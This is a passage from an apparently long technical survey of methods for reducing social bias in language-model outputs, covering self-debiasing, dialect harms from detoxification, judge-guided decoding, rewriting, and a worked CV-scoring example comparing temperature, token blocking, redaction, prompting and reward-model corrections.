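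Δ(w) = p(w | text) − p(w | invitation + text)

If Δ(w) is zero or positive, the word keeps its weight. If it is negative, the method multiplies the word's probability by e^(λΔ(w)), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. The method then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the invitation raises the probability of "she" in the nurse sentence from 0.80 to 0.90. Then Δ is −0.10, and with λ = 10 the word's weight is multiplied by 0.37. The new probabilities are 0.60 for "she", 0.30 for "he" and 0.10 for "they". With λ = 50, the factor reaches the lower limit of 0.01 set by Schick and colleagues, and the probability of "she" drops to about 0.04.

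Because Δ is a difference rather than a ratio, it can stay small for a rare word even when the invitation makes that word much more likely. If the invitation makes a rare slur ten times as likely, from 0.001 to 0.01, Δ is only −0.009, and with λ = 10 the slur loses just 9% of its weight. In DExperts, a tenfold ratio between the two additional models would cut the weight to a tenth at α = 1. Larger values of λ compensate for this, but they also penalize common words more heavily.

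Schick and colleagues give three reasons for not simply telling the model to write text that isn't sexist. Language models at the time often misunderstood negation. The indirect method also makes it easy to correct for several kinds of bias at once, by penalising a word if any one of several invitations makes it more likely. Their main reason is that a text introduced as "not racist" is probably about race in some way, so the instruction itself changes what the model writes about. Newer models follow such instructions much better, which mainly weakens the point about negation.

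On the 1,225 difficult openings, self-debiasing with λ = 10 reduced the average rate of six kinds of unwanted content from 39.4% to 28.8%, about as much as blocking 403 words did. Unlike blocking, it also reduced threats, from 16.2% to 11.3%. Raising λ to 100 lowered the average rate to 17.6%. On 100 of the openings, human raters also found a lower average rate, 12.7% compared with 25.2%, and judged the new text slightly more fluent.

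Schick and colleagues also tested for social stereotypes, using pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model should prefer the more stereotyped sentence half the time. RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, preferred it in 65.5% of pairs before self-debiasing and 58.8% after. For sexual orientation the result got worse, rising from 64.3% to 67.9%. In some of those pairs one sentence insults gay people and the other insults straight people, so self-debiasing flags both and does little to separate them.

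### When the filter removes a dialect

Every method with a bias signal depends on the quality of that signal. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested what happens to people whose language the signal mistakes for toxicity. They applied four techniques to GPT-2:

- further training on non-toxic text
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal representations at every step
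- GeDi, which steers with a second, smaller language model
- a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets by real people. With PPLM, perplexity roughly doubled on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety closest to the standard language, and rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on the matching White-aligned tweets. This ratio climbed to almost 400 as the researchers increased the strength of GeDi.

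Human raters found that all the modified models produced text that was more off-topic after prompts in African-American English than after White-aligned prompts. A speaker of the dialect would have to switch to standard English to get a useful answer.

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments from which all four techniques learn. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, the names of minorities become associated with toxicity. A filter trained on this data then suppresses both the dialect and mentions of minorities. Intervening earlier would not be enough, because one of the four techniques, further training on non-toxic text, relied on the same labels. Better annotation would address the cause, though it costs more. Self-debiasing doesn't use the labels, but the model learned what counts as offensive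 from web text, which also contains prejudice.

The usual tests can also hide this harm. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective API gives higher toxicity scores to text that is more likely to be African-American English. The correlation was modest, 0.16 for their openings, but a method can still lower its measured toxicity just by avoiding the dialect. The experiments on GPT-2 show why an overall fall in toxicity isn't enough evidence that a method is fair, though they don't show how large the effect would be in current models.

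### Choosing words with a judge model

More recent work replaces the toxicity classifier with a general language model that acts as a judge. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, wrote 200 sentences with a missing word, half in English and half in Urdu, each designed to elicit a stereotype about gender, race, religion, disability, age, class, nationality or appearance. Four models filled in the blanks. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored each word for fairness and fluency between 0 and 1.

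Raheem compared three ways of using these scores. In best-of-N, the model proposes eight words and the one with the best scores from the judge is kept. In the sequential method, the judge explains what is wrong with a word, such as implying that surgeons are men, and the model tries again, up to five times, until the fairness score reaches 0.8. In the constitutional method, the model checks its own word against eight fairness principles and revises it. The average fairness scores in English were as follows.

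| Model | No correction | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Best-of-N failed on the three small models because their eight proposals were often nearly the same word, so the judge had little to choose between. A specific explanation helped far more than more attempts did. The sequential method also did best in Urdu, with scores from 0.84 to 0.92.

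The study also applied the methods word by word to longer text, generating 20 words from each of ten English openings. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, but the small models lost much of their fluency. To save computation, Raheem added a check that runs the full method only on words that could carry a stereotype. The check flagged 13% of words with GPT-4o-mini but 95% with Gemma 3, where it saved no computation.

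These fairness scores are less impressive than they look, because the same judge both guides the revisions and scores the result. The sequential method keeps revising until the judge's score is high enough, so a high final score is partly guaranteed. The constitutional method also keeps a revision only if the judge's score improves. Raheem acknowledges that the study relies on a single judge and has no human raters. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) had already described a precaution against this circularity, which was to filter with one classifier and evaluate with another.

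A judge that scores one text at a time also has trouble with bias in how often something appears across many texts. For an opening about a new lead surgeon, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the nurses looked to "him for guidance". The judge gave this a fairness score of 0.30 and gave the corrected version, with "her", a score of 1.00. But making one surgeon male isn't unfair, while making nearly all of them male is a stereotype. A method that always chose "her" would get perfect scores even though it made every surgeon female.

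### Rewriting finished text

One way to rewrite a finished text is keyword replacement, which Gallegos and colleagues describe as a two-step process. A detector, which may be a list or a classifier, finds the words responsible for the bias, and then a model proposes replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. Some methods combine a classifier with a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's output, and replace the words that contributed most. Others hide the words that reveal a group and have a model fill the gaps.

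Replacing "her" with "their" is enough to make "Every nurse should bring her badge" neutral. "She is a nurse" is harder, because swapping the pronoun alone gives "They is a nurse". A second set of methods therefore treats the task as translation from biased English into neutral English. Training such a translator requires many pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one biased and one neutral. Several research groups produce these pairs by applying hand-written rules to gendered sentences. Another group starts with gender-fair sentences and adds bias to them. The translator then learns to remove the added bias, and its target is always a natural sentence.

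Both families can remove too much. If the nurse is a particular woman, "she" is correct, and deleting it loses information. A rewriter that replaces "mothers" with "parents" in a text about maternity leave changes what the text says. Gallegos and colleagues also warn that detectors may flag the writing style of some groups more than others, which is the same problem as with dialect. Translators correct only the kinds of bias for which someone has built a set of paired sentences.

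Some differences between groups are visible only when texts are compared. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that three language models had written for particular audiences. Messages for men used more confident language than otherwise matching messages for women, which used warmer words. Islam therefore rewrote the messages in pairs, of which 660 differed in the audience's gender and 1,980 in its age.

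The study separates the roles that Raheem's combines. One model proposes small edits to make the two messages more alike. Another checks whether each edit reduces the difference in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth, and fixed rules reject edits that change too much of the wording. A third model, which isn't told which messages have changed, then rates the difference between the two from 0 to 3. If no edit passes, the study keeps the original pair in its results.

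The most flexible of the methods that edit one message per pair tries editing each message and keeps the better result. It changed 37% of the gender pairs and reduced the average rated difference in style by 0.022 points across all gender pairs, or about 0.06 points across only the pairs it changed. For age, the average reduction was 0.026 points. These effects are statistically reliable but very small, and Islam doesn't claim that a reader would notice them. An automatic check flagged possible changes of meaning in nearly a quarter of all pairs, a total that includes the unedited ones. In one case, the rewriter had changed which age group the message addressed.

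Rewriting can also improve one measure of bias while worsening another. The edits targeted an index that combines words expressing agency, certainty and commands. Simple word substitutions cut the average gap in this index between messages for men and messages for women from 0.73 to 0.31. Yet two independent evaluators rated the difference in style between the two sets of messages as larger after editing, by 0.05 and 0.06 points. A company that checked only the index would have missed this increase.

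The absolute levels in these measurements are unreliable. Changing the evaluator in Islam's study moved the ratings by up to 0.78 points, many times the size of the effects, and rewording the instructions moved them by up to 0.27. Comparisons between edited and unedited text by the same evaluator were more reliable, and most went in the same direction under both evaluators. The same is true of self-debiasing. Perspective API flagged unwanted content almost twice as often as human raters did, but the method roughly halved unwanted content by either measure.

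Results no longer agree when experiments differ in more than the evaluator. Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM reduced the share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation from 48% to 17%, whereas Liu and colleagues found almost no change, from 52.0% to 51.8%. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per opening with PPLM instead of 25, so each opening had fewer chances to produce a toxic one. The size of the model and the classifier also differed.

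### What the methods assume about the output

All these methods assume that bias shows in the words. A word list needs a forbidden word, an anti-expert needs a word that it favours, and a rewriter needs a phrase to replace. This assumption is doubtful even for text. The bias in Islam's messages is visible only when someone compares them. Bias can also build up over a conversation. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, found that models which gave careful answers to single questions drifted into stereotypes over several turns. They criticise existing corrections to token probabilities for staying the same from turn to turn, and propose dampening the parts of the network linked to bias by an amount that depends on the conversation so far.

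The methods also assume that many different outputs are acceptable. Blocking is tolerable because a chatbot that can't use one word can usually find another. Flattening the distribution makes sense if the less likely words are about as good as the likely ones, and rewriting works because two sentences can mean the same thing. In the nurse sentence, "she", "he" and "they" are all fine. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, there was less freedom because each text had to match a given label, and more variety led to more mismatches. The researchers could fix these by changing the label to fit the text, which isn't possible when the output is itself the label, as when a model rates a CV.

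## The argument that scores need earlier mitigation

The methods for text rest on assumptions that a bare score doesn't seem to meet. This suggests an argument with four premises:

1. A reader can recognise biased text by its words, but a 6 is biased only in comparison with the score of another input, or with the score the person deserves.
2. Variety is a merit in text and an error in a score.
3. Every number on the scale is the right score for someone, so an engineer cannot block any of them.
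4. A rewriter that receives only the number has nothing to work on.

By this argument, reducing bias in scores requires intervening earlier in the pipeline, for instance in the training data, the training objective or the prompt.

These premises use definitions from Gallegos and colleagues, who don't make the argument themselves in their discussion of mitigation. No published source seems to state it in full, so the version above is a reconstruction. Other researchers have favoured early intervention for different reasons.

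### Published reasons for intervening early

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, come closest. They study models that score students' answers in the California Science Test, where some of the students are still learning English. Training such a model minimises its average error over all the examples, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size:

∇R = Σ (n(g) / n) ∇R(g)

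R is the average error over all n training examples, and R(g) is the average error within group g, which has n(g) examples. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which the training procedure uses to update the parameters. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of the data. A model can therefore reach a low average error while treating the phrasing of fluent speakers as a sign of scientific knowledge, and it will then underrate English learners who know the material. To address this, Wang and colleagues add synthetic high-scoring answers in the style of English learners to the training data.

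This is an argument from causes. The imbalance is in the training data, so that is where they repair it. But engineers can often correct a fault somewhere other than where it arose. (Glasses work without changing the eye.)

The example suggests a better reason. Suppose 100 English learners get a 3, of whom 80 deserve it and 20 deserve a 4. Someone who has only the scores and the group labels can add 0.2 to each score. That brings the group's average error to zero, but none of the 100 students gets the score they deserve. To tell the 20 from the 80, a method needs access to the answers themselves. This is an advantage of acting before the model has reduced an answer to a number, but gaining it doesn't require acting before or during training.

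*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of systems that rank people or products, notes that pre-processing tackles existing bias early, and that post-processing may face legal challenges because it changes results at the stage of the decision. But post-processing can guarantee protected groups a share of the visible places. These points apply equally to rankings that involve no language model, so they don't support the idea that numbers need different treatment from text.

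### What a single number can reveal

The premise that a score of 6 can be called biased only by comparison with other scores follows almost directly from how Gallegos and colleagues define fairness. One of their definitions, invariance, requires the model's outputs to be identical, under some chosen measure, when one group in the input is replaced with another. Another, group fairness, requires a statistic such as the error rate to differ between groups by no more than a small amount ε. Both definitions require more than one output, so neither can be used to classify a single 6 as fair or biased.

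The other possible comparison is with the score the person deserved. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used a public dataset of more than 25,000 student essays to study GPT-4o as a marker. The researchers also had GPT-4o infer the students' gender and first-language background. GPT-4o's scoring error for non-native English speakers was larger when it correctly identified them as non-native. Nobody could have discovered this from its scores alone. The finding doesn't prove that recognising the students caused the larger error, because the essays that are easiest to identify as non-native may also be the hardest to score.

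Even a consistent difference between groups can be hard to interpret. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examined a model's scores for essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The scores were offset in a consistent direction depending on the writer's first language. The researchers could not yet tell whether the offset was bias or a real difference in proficiency.

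The other half of the premise, that readers can recognise biased text by its words, is too strong. Gallegos and colleagues describe one kind of bias in text, local bias, as a difference in how likely the same words are after "The man was known for" and after "The woman was known for". Finding this bias requires comparing two inputs, as with the climate messages in Islam's study. Readers can still recognise some biased text, such as a slur, without a comparison, which they can't do with any score.

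This narrower contrast still matters for methods that use a detector. The judge model in Raheem's experiments could rate a single word such as "him" because the word has a gender and the sentence around it mentioned a surgeon or a nurse. To rate a 6 given to a CV, the same judge would have to score the CV itself. This repeats the original task, and the judge may have the same bias as the first model.

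### Temperature and blocking in the running example

Variety is valuable in text, and Gallegos and colleagues count preserving it among the biggest challenges for methods that change decoding. Scores should differ between good and mediocre CVs, but any variation when the same CV is scored again is error. A higher temperature reduces the useful differences between CVs and increases this error.

In the running example, the model gives scores of 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 when the CV has name A, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 when it has name B. The probability-weighted means are 7.10 and 6.75, so name A raises the mean by 0.35 points. A stronger CV, C, also with name A, has probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, which give a mean of 7.55. The difference in quality therefore raises the mean by 0.45 points.

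Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The gap between the names falls from 0.35 to 0.20, but CV C's lead also falls, from 0.45 to 0.29. The effect of the name therefore only drops from 78% to 71% of the effect of the difference in quality.

Higher temperatures don't help much more. If only these three numbers matter, then at a high temperature T the mean is approximately

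7 + (z(8) − z(6)) / (3T)

where z(6) and z(8) are the original logits. The difference z(8) − z(6) is 0.41 for name A, −0.98 for name B and 2.48 for CV C. The gap between the names is therefore proportional to 1.39 and the lead of CV C to about 2.08. Both shrink towards zero as the temperature rises, but their ratio settles at two thirds.

With a pass mark of 7, changing the temperature doesn't change who passes, because the mean is above 7 exactly when an 8 is more likely than a 6, and the temperature doesn't affect which is more likely. Name A still passes and name B still fails, however small the gap between their mean scores becomes. Changing the temperature also has no effect on greedy decoding.

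If the software samples a single score instead, the extra randomness directly causes more ranking errors. The weaker CV scores higher than CV C in 14.5% of independent draws at temperature 1 and in 22% at temperature 2. An employer who raised the temperature as a fairness measure would reduce the effect of the name partly by making more mistakes about all candidates.

Blocking is worse, although one version of it looks surprisingly good in theory. An engineer who compares the two distributions will see that the name B version gets a 6 twice as often, and might block the token "6".

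| Change | Gap between names | Lead of CV C | Gap as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.45 | 78% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 71% |
| Block "6" | 0.13 | 0.26 | 49% |
| Block "7" | 0.65 | 0.65 | 101% |
| Block "8" | 0.18 | 0.16 | 115% |

Blocking "6" cuts the gap to about 0.13 and does better than the higher temperature on both measures. It also makes a 6 impossible for everyone, including applicants who deserve one, so every applicant reaches the pass mark. A weak CV with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for 6, 7 and 8 had a mean of 6.14, far below the others. With "6" blocked, only 7 and 8 remain, and their probabilities happen to favour 8 slightly more than they do for the first CV. The weak CV now averages 7.40, just above the 7.38 of the much better first CV under name A.

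The other rows show that the result depends arbitrarily on which score is blocked. Blocking "7" nearly doubles the gap, because it forces the model to choose between the two scores on which the names differ most. Blocking "8" makes the name matter more than the difference in quality. A list of forbidden scores would depend on where the bias happened to fall in one set of examples, unlike a list of slurs, which has a rationale that applies to every sentence.

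The engineer could also block "6" only for applicants with names like B. Their mean would rise to 7.25 while name A's stayed at 7.10, so the bias would reverse. Once the method depends on the applicant's group, a small change to the probabilities or to the finished score could close the gap without removing a number from the scale.

The premise that every number is right for someone rules out blocking any score on the scale, but not making one less likely. Answers off the scale, such as an 11 out of 10, can still be blocked. If a model gives almost everyone a 7, lowering the probability of "7" could reveal differences between CVs that the repeated 7s had hidden. In that case, more variation between applicants' scores would be an improvement.

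### Lists, longer numbers and written reasons

The running example involves one applicant and one token. Methods for text can behave quite differently when the answer is longer.

Suppose an employer asks a model to score twenty CVs in one answer. Logit suppression penalises tokens the model has already used, and in a short list of numbers a single use is enough for the full penalty. If the first applicant gets a 7, the weight of "7" drops by a factor of about 1,800 for the second. If the second applicant's CV is identical, they would have a 40% chance of getting a 6 and a 60% chance of getting an 8, and would almost never get a 7.

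Once 6, 7 and 8 have all appeared, the penalty applies equally to each of them, so it no longer changes their probabilities relative to each other. Instead, it favors numbers the model hasn't used yet. If 9 started with a probability of 0.1%, and 6, 7 and 8 were the only other possible scores, its probability would rise to about 64%. The scores would therefore depend heavily on the order of the CVs. This would also happen if the model scored each CV in a separate run but the software kept a shared count.

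No-repeat blocking causes a similar problem. If each number and each comma is one token, a rule against repeating any run of three tokens prevents the model from writing "7, 7, 7", because the third 7 would repeat the run "7, 7". So three equally good applicants in a row cannot get equal scores. A rule against reusing a number is correct for a ranking, where each place belongs to only one applicant.

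On a scale up to 100, a model may write 75 as a "7" followed by a "5". Forbidding the token "7" everywhere would then remove 19 scores, including 17 and 97. Changing the temperature can also shift the scores. Suppose the model is choosing between scores in the high seventies and low eighties, with a 90% chance that the first digit is "7" and a 10% chance that it is "8". Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a score in the eighties to 25% and makes the second digit less predictable. A method that works on tokens also doesn't account for how close scores are in value. For example, 79 is closer to 80 than to 70, but it shares its first digit with 70 and no digits with 80.

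Written reasons are a more serious problem for the argument, because a rewriter can edit them. For example, the model might write "strong technical record" under name A, and under name B add that the applicant "may struggle with clients", although nothing in the CV supports this. A detector could find the unsupported remark, and a rewriter could delete it.

This can change the score only if the model writes its reasons first. In that case, software could pause the model after the reasons, remove the remark, and let it continue from the corrected text. This would reduce the gap to the extent that the name affected the score through that remark. But the name is still in the CV, so it can also influence the score directly. Deleting the name before the model reads the corrected reasons and gives its score would prevent that, as long as the rest of the CV doesn't reveal the group.

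If the model writes the score before the reasons, editing the reasons leaves the score unchanged. The edit may do harm, because it removes the remark about clients, which was the one visible sign that something had gone wrong. A recruiter who reads the edited version will see a low score with a respectable explanation.

### Reward models, which have no decoding step

The argument looks most convincing for models that never choose a score token. The commonest are reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model reads a prompt and a possible response and returns one number, with higher numbers for responses that people are likely to prefer. In many of them, as *BiasReducer* (2026) sets out, the last step is a regression head with a simple formula:

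r = w · h + b

Here h is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response inside the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. A rewriter would receive the resulting score, a single number such as −6.02.

Such a number means even less on its own than a 6 out of 10. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses, and the loss for each pair,

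−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

contains only the difference between the two rewards. The function σ turns this difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) points out that the scale is arbitrary, so that even the average margin between good and bad responses is not comparable across models.

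Comparisons do reveal bias. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short statement of identity to the start of otherwise identical answers. One of their reward models, based on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit, preferred the answer that began "I am a woman" to the one that began "I am a man" in 90% of comparisons. The preference could also outweigh quality. When the researchers added the female prefix only to the worse of two answers, the model's accuracy at picking the better one fell by 18 percentage points, from about 79%. People rarely introduce legal advice this way, so these figures measure the model's sensitivity to an explicit signal more than its bias in ordinary use.

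In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) had language models answer controversial questions from the perspective of different groups and then scored the answers. The average rewards were −5.57 for male, −5.47 for female and −6.02 for non-binary perspectives. An average of −6.02 doesn't look unfair until it is compared with the other two. The answers also differed in content, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of group identity.

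Both groups chose an early remedy. Kumar and colleagues augmented the training data, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model, but neither group argues that late methods cannot work. The formula leaves three places for a late correction, and researchers have tried all of them: the representation h, the weights w and the finished reward r.

*SteerRM* (2026) suppresses selected features in the model's internal representations while the model runs. *BiasReducer* changes no parameters except w. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects finished rewards using only a batch of responses and their scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) also intervenes at inference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes another correction for finished reward models.

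Most of this work deals with biases of style, such as a preference for long, confident or neatly formatted answers. Length is easy to measure, and developers broadly agree that it shouldn't earn a reward by itself, whereas a person's group is often unknown and may be linked to differences that should affect the score. The experiments therefore don't show that the same corrections would work for social bias. But they do show that late mitigation is possible for a score produced without a decoding step.

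### The missing premise

If all four premises are true, they rule out a blocklist of numbers, a flatter distribution and a rewriter that receives a bare score. The conclusion that mitigation must come earlier also depends on a fifth premise, that there are no other late methods.

That premise is false even within the survey's own taxonomy. Its intra-processing methods include adjusting the breadth of a trained model's attention to improve a fairness measure, which need not concern words. An engineer could run the model on pairs of CVs with different names and choose the setting that produces the smallest counterfactual gap without losing much accuracy. The removable debiasing modules the survey describes could also work with a numeric output. Gallegos and colleagues note that research on both approaches is limited, so it is unclear how well they would work.

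The premise about rewriters concerns the information they receive. A function that receives only a 6 has to treat every 6 alike, whether the applicant deserved it or lost a point because of a name. It could treat them differently if it also received the applicant's group, the CV, or the score the model returns when the name is swapped. A text rewriter has an advantage only because a sentence usually contains some of this information.

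The premises also don't establish how early to intervene. They give some reason to act before the score is fixed, because more information is available then, but no reason to prefer new training data to changing the model's internal representations at inference.

Early mitigation is also not guaranteed to work. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put descriptions of demographic groups before the input to several reward models, which counts as pre-processing in the survey's taxonomy. The prompts had little effect on how well the models matched those groups' opinions. In a test of stereotypes, they made two of five models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely, with little change in the other two. The prompts asked the models to take a group's perspective, not to be fair, so the experiment only partly tests prompting as a remedy. Still, an engineer who moved a correction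 from the output to the prompt because of the four premises might gain nothing.

The argument may not apply to three kinds of late method. The first corrects number preference, such as a tendency to give too many 7s. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato et al., 2026) does this by adding correction terms to the logits of the number tokens. Every score stays available, so the method avoids the problem of blocking a score that is right for someone. But a model can overuse 7 without treating any group unfairly, and correcting this may leave the gap between groups unchanged.

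Developers can also remove the group signal while the model runs, either by combining its results for several versions of a CV or by changing its internal representations. This builds the necessary comparison into how the score is calculated, so no one has to recognise a biased number afterwards.

The last is score adjustment. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of how language models treat socioeconomic background in college admissions, lists it among the available remedies. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* concludes that calibration could in principle remove the offset in its TOEFL scores because the offset is consistent. It adds that someone must first show that the offset is bias, since otherwise the correction would take away points that some writers had earned.

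## Intervening earlier: inputs, training data and training objectives

Researchers have tried early methods on models that return scores or decisions, so the case for acting early doesn't have to rest on the weaknesses of late methods. An employer who uses someone else's model can change the input, but changing the training data or objective requires access to the model's weights, or at least a provider that offers fine-tuning.

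### Removing names and other identifiers

Redaction deletes or masks identifying details before the model reads the text. When it works perfectly, it closes the counterfactual gap for those details, and the proof takes one line. Let ρ stand for the redaction step, and let x(A) and x(B) be the same CV with the two names from the running example. If ρ turns both into the same text, then

s(ρ(x(A))) − s(ρ(x(B))) = 0

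whatever the scoring function s may be. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) contains a more general version of this proof. Nothing in it depends on the form of the output, so it covers score tokens, weighted means and regression heads alike. Both versions of the CV would get the score that the model gives it without a name, which could be 7.10, 6.75 or something else. (If the software samples its scores, two runs can still differ by chance.)

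In practice, redaction software misses some identifiers. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a CV-sorting tool that is already in use and redacts identifiers before scoring. Across 300 CVs, the tool removed every email address, 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers. The surname figure was measured after a fix to the software. Before the fix, the tool didn't recognise names with a middle initial, so "Ada K. Lovelace" would have reached the model intact.

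The applicant's name made little difference in this tool. Swapping in names that suggest another gender or ethnicity changed a score by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, close to the effect of changing the phone number, and moved at most one CV into or out of the top priority group. Masking the applicant's affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, had about twice the effect of swapping names. The institutions in these CVs were invented, so real, prestigious ones would probably matter more.

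More careful redaction is possible. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluated bc2, a redaction tool for "race-blind charging", in which prosecutors decide on charges without seeing details that reveal race. Only 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained a name, a physical description or an explicit mention of race, and 6.7% contained one of the proxies that bc2 targets, such as a location. Many of these leaks were borderline, like the name of a motorway or a county.

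### Why proxies survive

Redaction works from a list of things to remove, but clues to a person's group are spread across the whole text. Clues that reveal little on their own can reveal a lot together. If they occur independently within each group, they combine by multiplication:

P(B | clues) / P(A | clues) = (P(B) / P(A)) × r(1) × r(2) × … × r(n)

Here r(i) is the frequency of clue i in group B divided by its frequency in group A. Suppose the groups are equally large and a CV contains five clues, each twice as common in group B. One clue alone makes group B 67% likely, which seems too weak to justify a redaction rule, but all five together make it 97% likely, or odds of 32 to 1.

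*Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 CVs whose stated languages were identical in every version, so that languages couldn't reveal the group. The group could still be inferred from the remaining prose at a rate of 0.757. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) turned 100 neutral CVs from Singapore into 4,000 versions without names, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The listed languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped reveal gender.

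Applicants who have a language model write their CV may unknowingly add clues to their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that a simple statistical model could still predict gender from the word choice in German CVs written by language models, even after the CVs were anonymised and converted to gender-neutral wording. The words that predicted gender were themselves neutral, but the language models had apparently used different ones to describe men and women. Ethnicity was barely recoverable.

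If someone's group can be inferred from clues in the input, there is a risk of a biased score but no proof of one, since the scoring model may not use those clues. Audits can also make bias appear where there is none. When *Beyond the Name* used the common method of forcing a model to choose between two CVs, one group's selection rate appeared to be only 0.39 times the other's, but format and position in the prompt had caused the difference.

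Removing every clue to gender or ethnicity from a CV isn't realistic, because the CV would lose much of its value to an employer. In the earlier example, a model takes a point off for an evening college that only group B attended. Redacting names doesn't change the score. Redacting the college restores the point, but it also hides what the applicant studied.

Hiding a patient's group can itself cause bias. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes MELD, a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant. It relies on creatinine, a substance in the blood that indicates how well the kidneys work. Women typically have less creatinine than men, so applying the same standard to both sexes underestimates women's kidney problems and lowers their chance of a transplant. Deleting the patient's sex from the record would not correct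 this error.

If group membership can matter, an engineer might try including it in the model's input. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) used about 24,000 student essays to train two versions of a small language model, one on the essays alone and the other on the essays plus a line giving the student's gender, ethnicity, disability, economic background and status as an English learner. Agreement with human markers, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.727 without the extra line and 0.656 with it. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements most.

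The extra line also made fairness worse. The essay-only model's errors did not differ significantly between groups in 15 of 19 comparisons, compared with 12 for the model with the extra line. On the six-point scale, students with disabilities received an average of 2.36 from human raters, 2.56 from the essay-only model and 2.76 from the model with the extra line. The extra line inflated scores, most of all for disadvantaged groups, without teaching the model when a student's background should count. Ch'ng and Chua tried only a crude way of adding the information, so a better design might do less harm.

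### Asking the model not to discriminate

An employer can also leave the group visible and tell the model to ignore it. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a visa, where a yes was always good for the person. They then varied the person's age, gender and race to get 9,450 prompts.

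The researchers didn't wait for Claude 2.0 to answer. They read off the probability of "yes", which makes the experiment more relevant to scores than its format suggests. With p as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", they computed

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

and estimated how much each characteristic changed it compared with a white man aged 60. They called this change the discrimination score. If the man has a 50% chance of a yes, a discrimination score of +1 means 73% for the other person.

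Without added instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. Tamkin and colleagues then added different statements to the prompts. In one of the most effective, they told the model that the full profile was visible only because of a technical quirk and that using protected characteristics was illegal. They then asked it to imagine the profile with those characteristics removed and to make the decision it would have made in that case.

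The average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. Checking the correlation is necessary because a model that gives everyone the same answer has a discrimination score of zero but is useless. Since the questions had no correct answers, the correlation shows that the instruction mostly preserved the model's pattern of answers, but not whether those answers were sound.

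Even in this experiment, the measured discrimination varied about as much with the style of the question as with the choice of instruction. It increased when the questions were written emotionally and decreased when they were written as a formal list of facts. The descriptions were only a paragraph long, and such instructions have failed in more realistic hiring scenarios.

Asking the model to explain itself is no more dependable. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify bias with their Singapore CVs, but in the triage experiment by Lee and colleagues, having the model reason before answering narrowed the gaps. Anyone who changes a prompt to reduce bias therefore has to measure the gap again with the new prompt, on the model and kind of document they will use.

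### Swapped copies and a penalty on the gap

An engineer who can train the model has more direct ways to make it ignore a name. The simplest is counterfactual augmentation, in which the engineer copies each CV in the training data, swaps names A and B, and keeps the score the same. For example, a CV with name B and a score of 7 gets a copy with name A and a score of 7.

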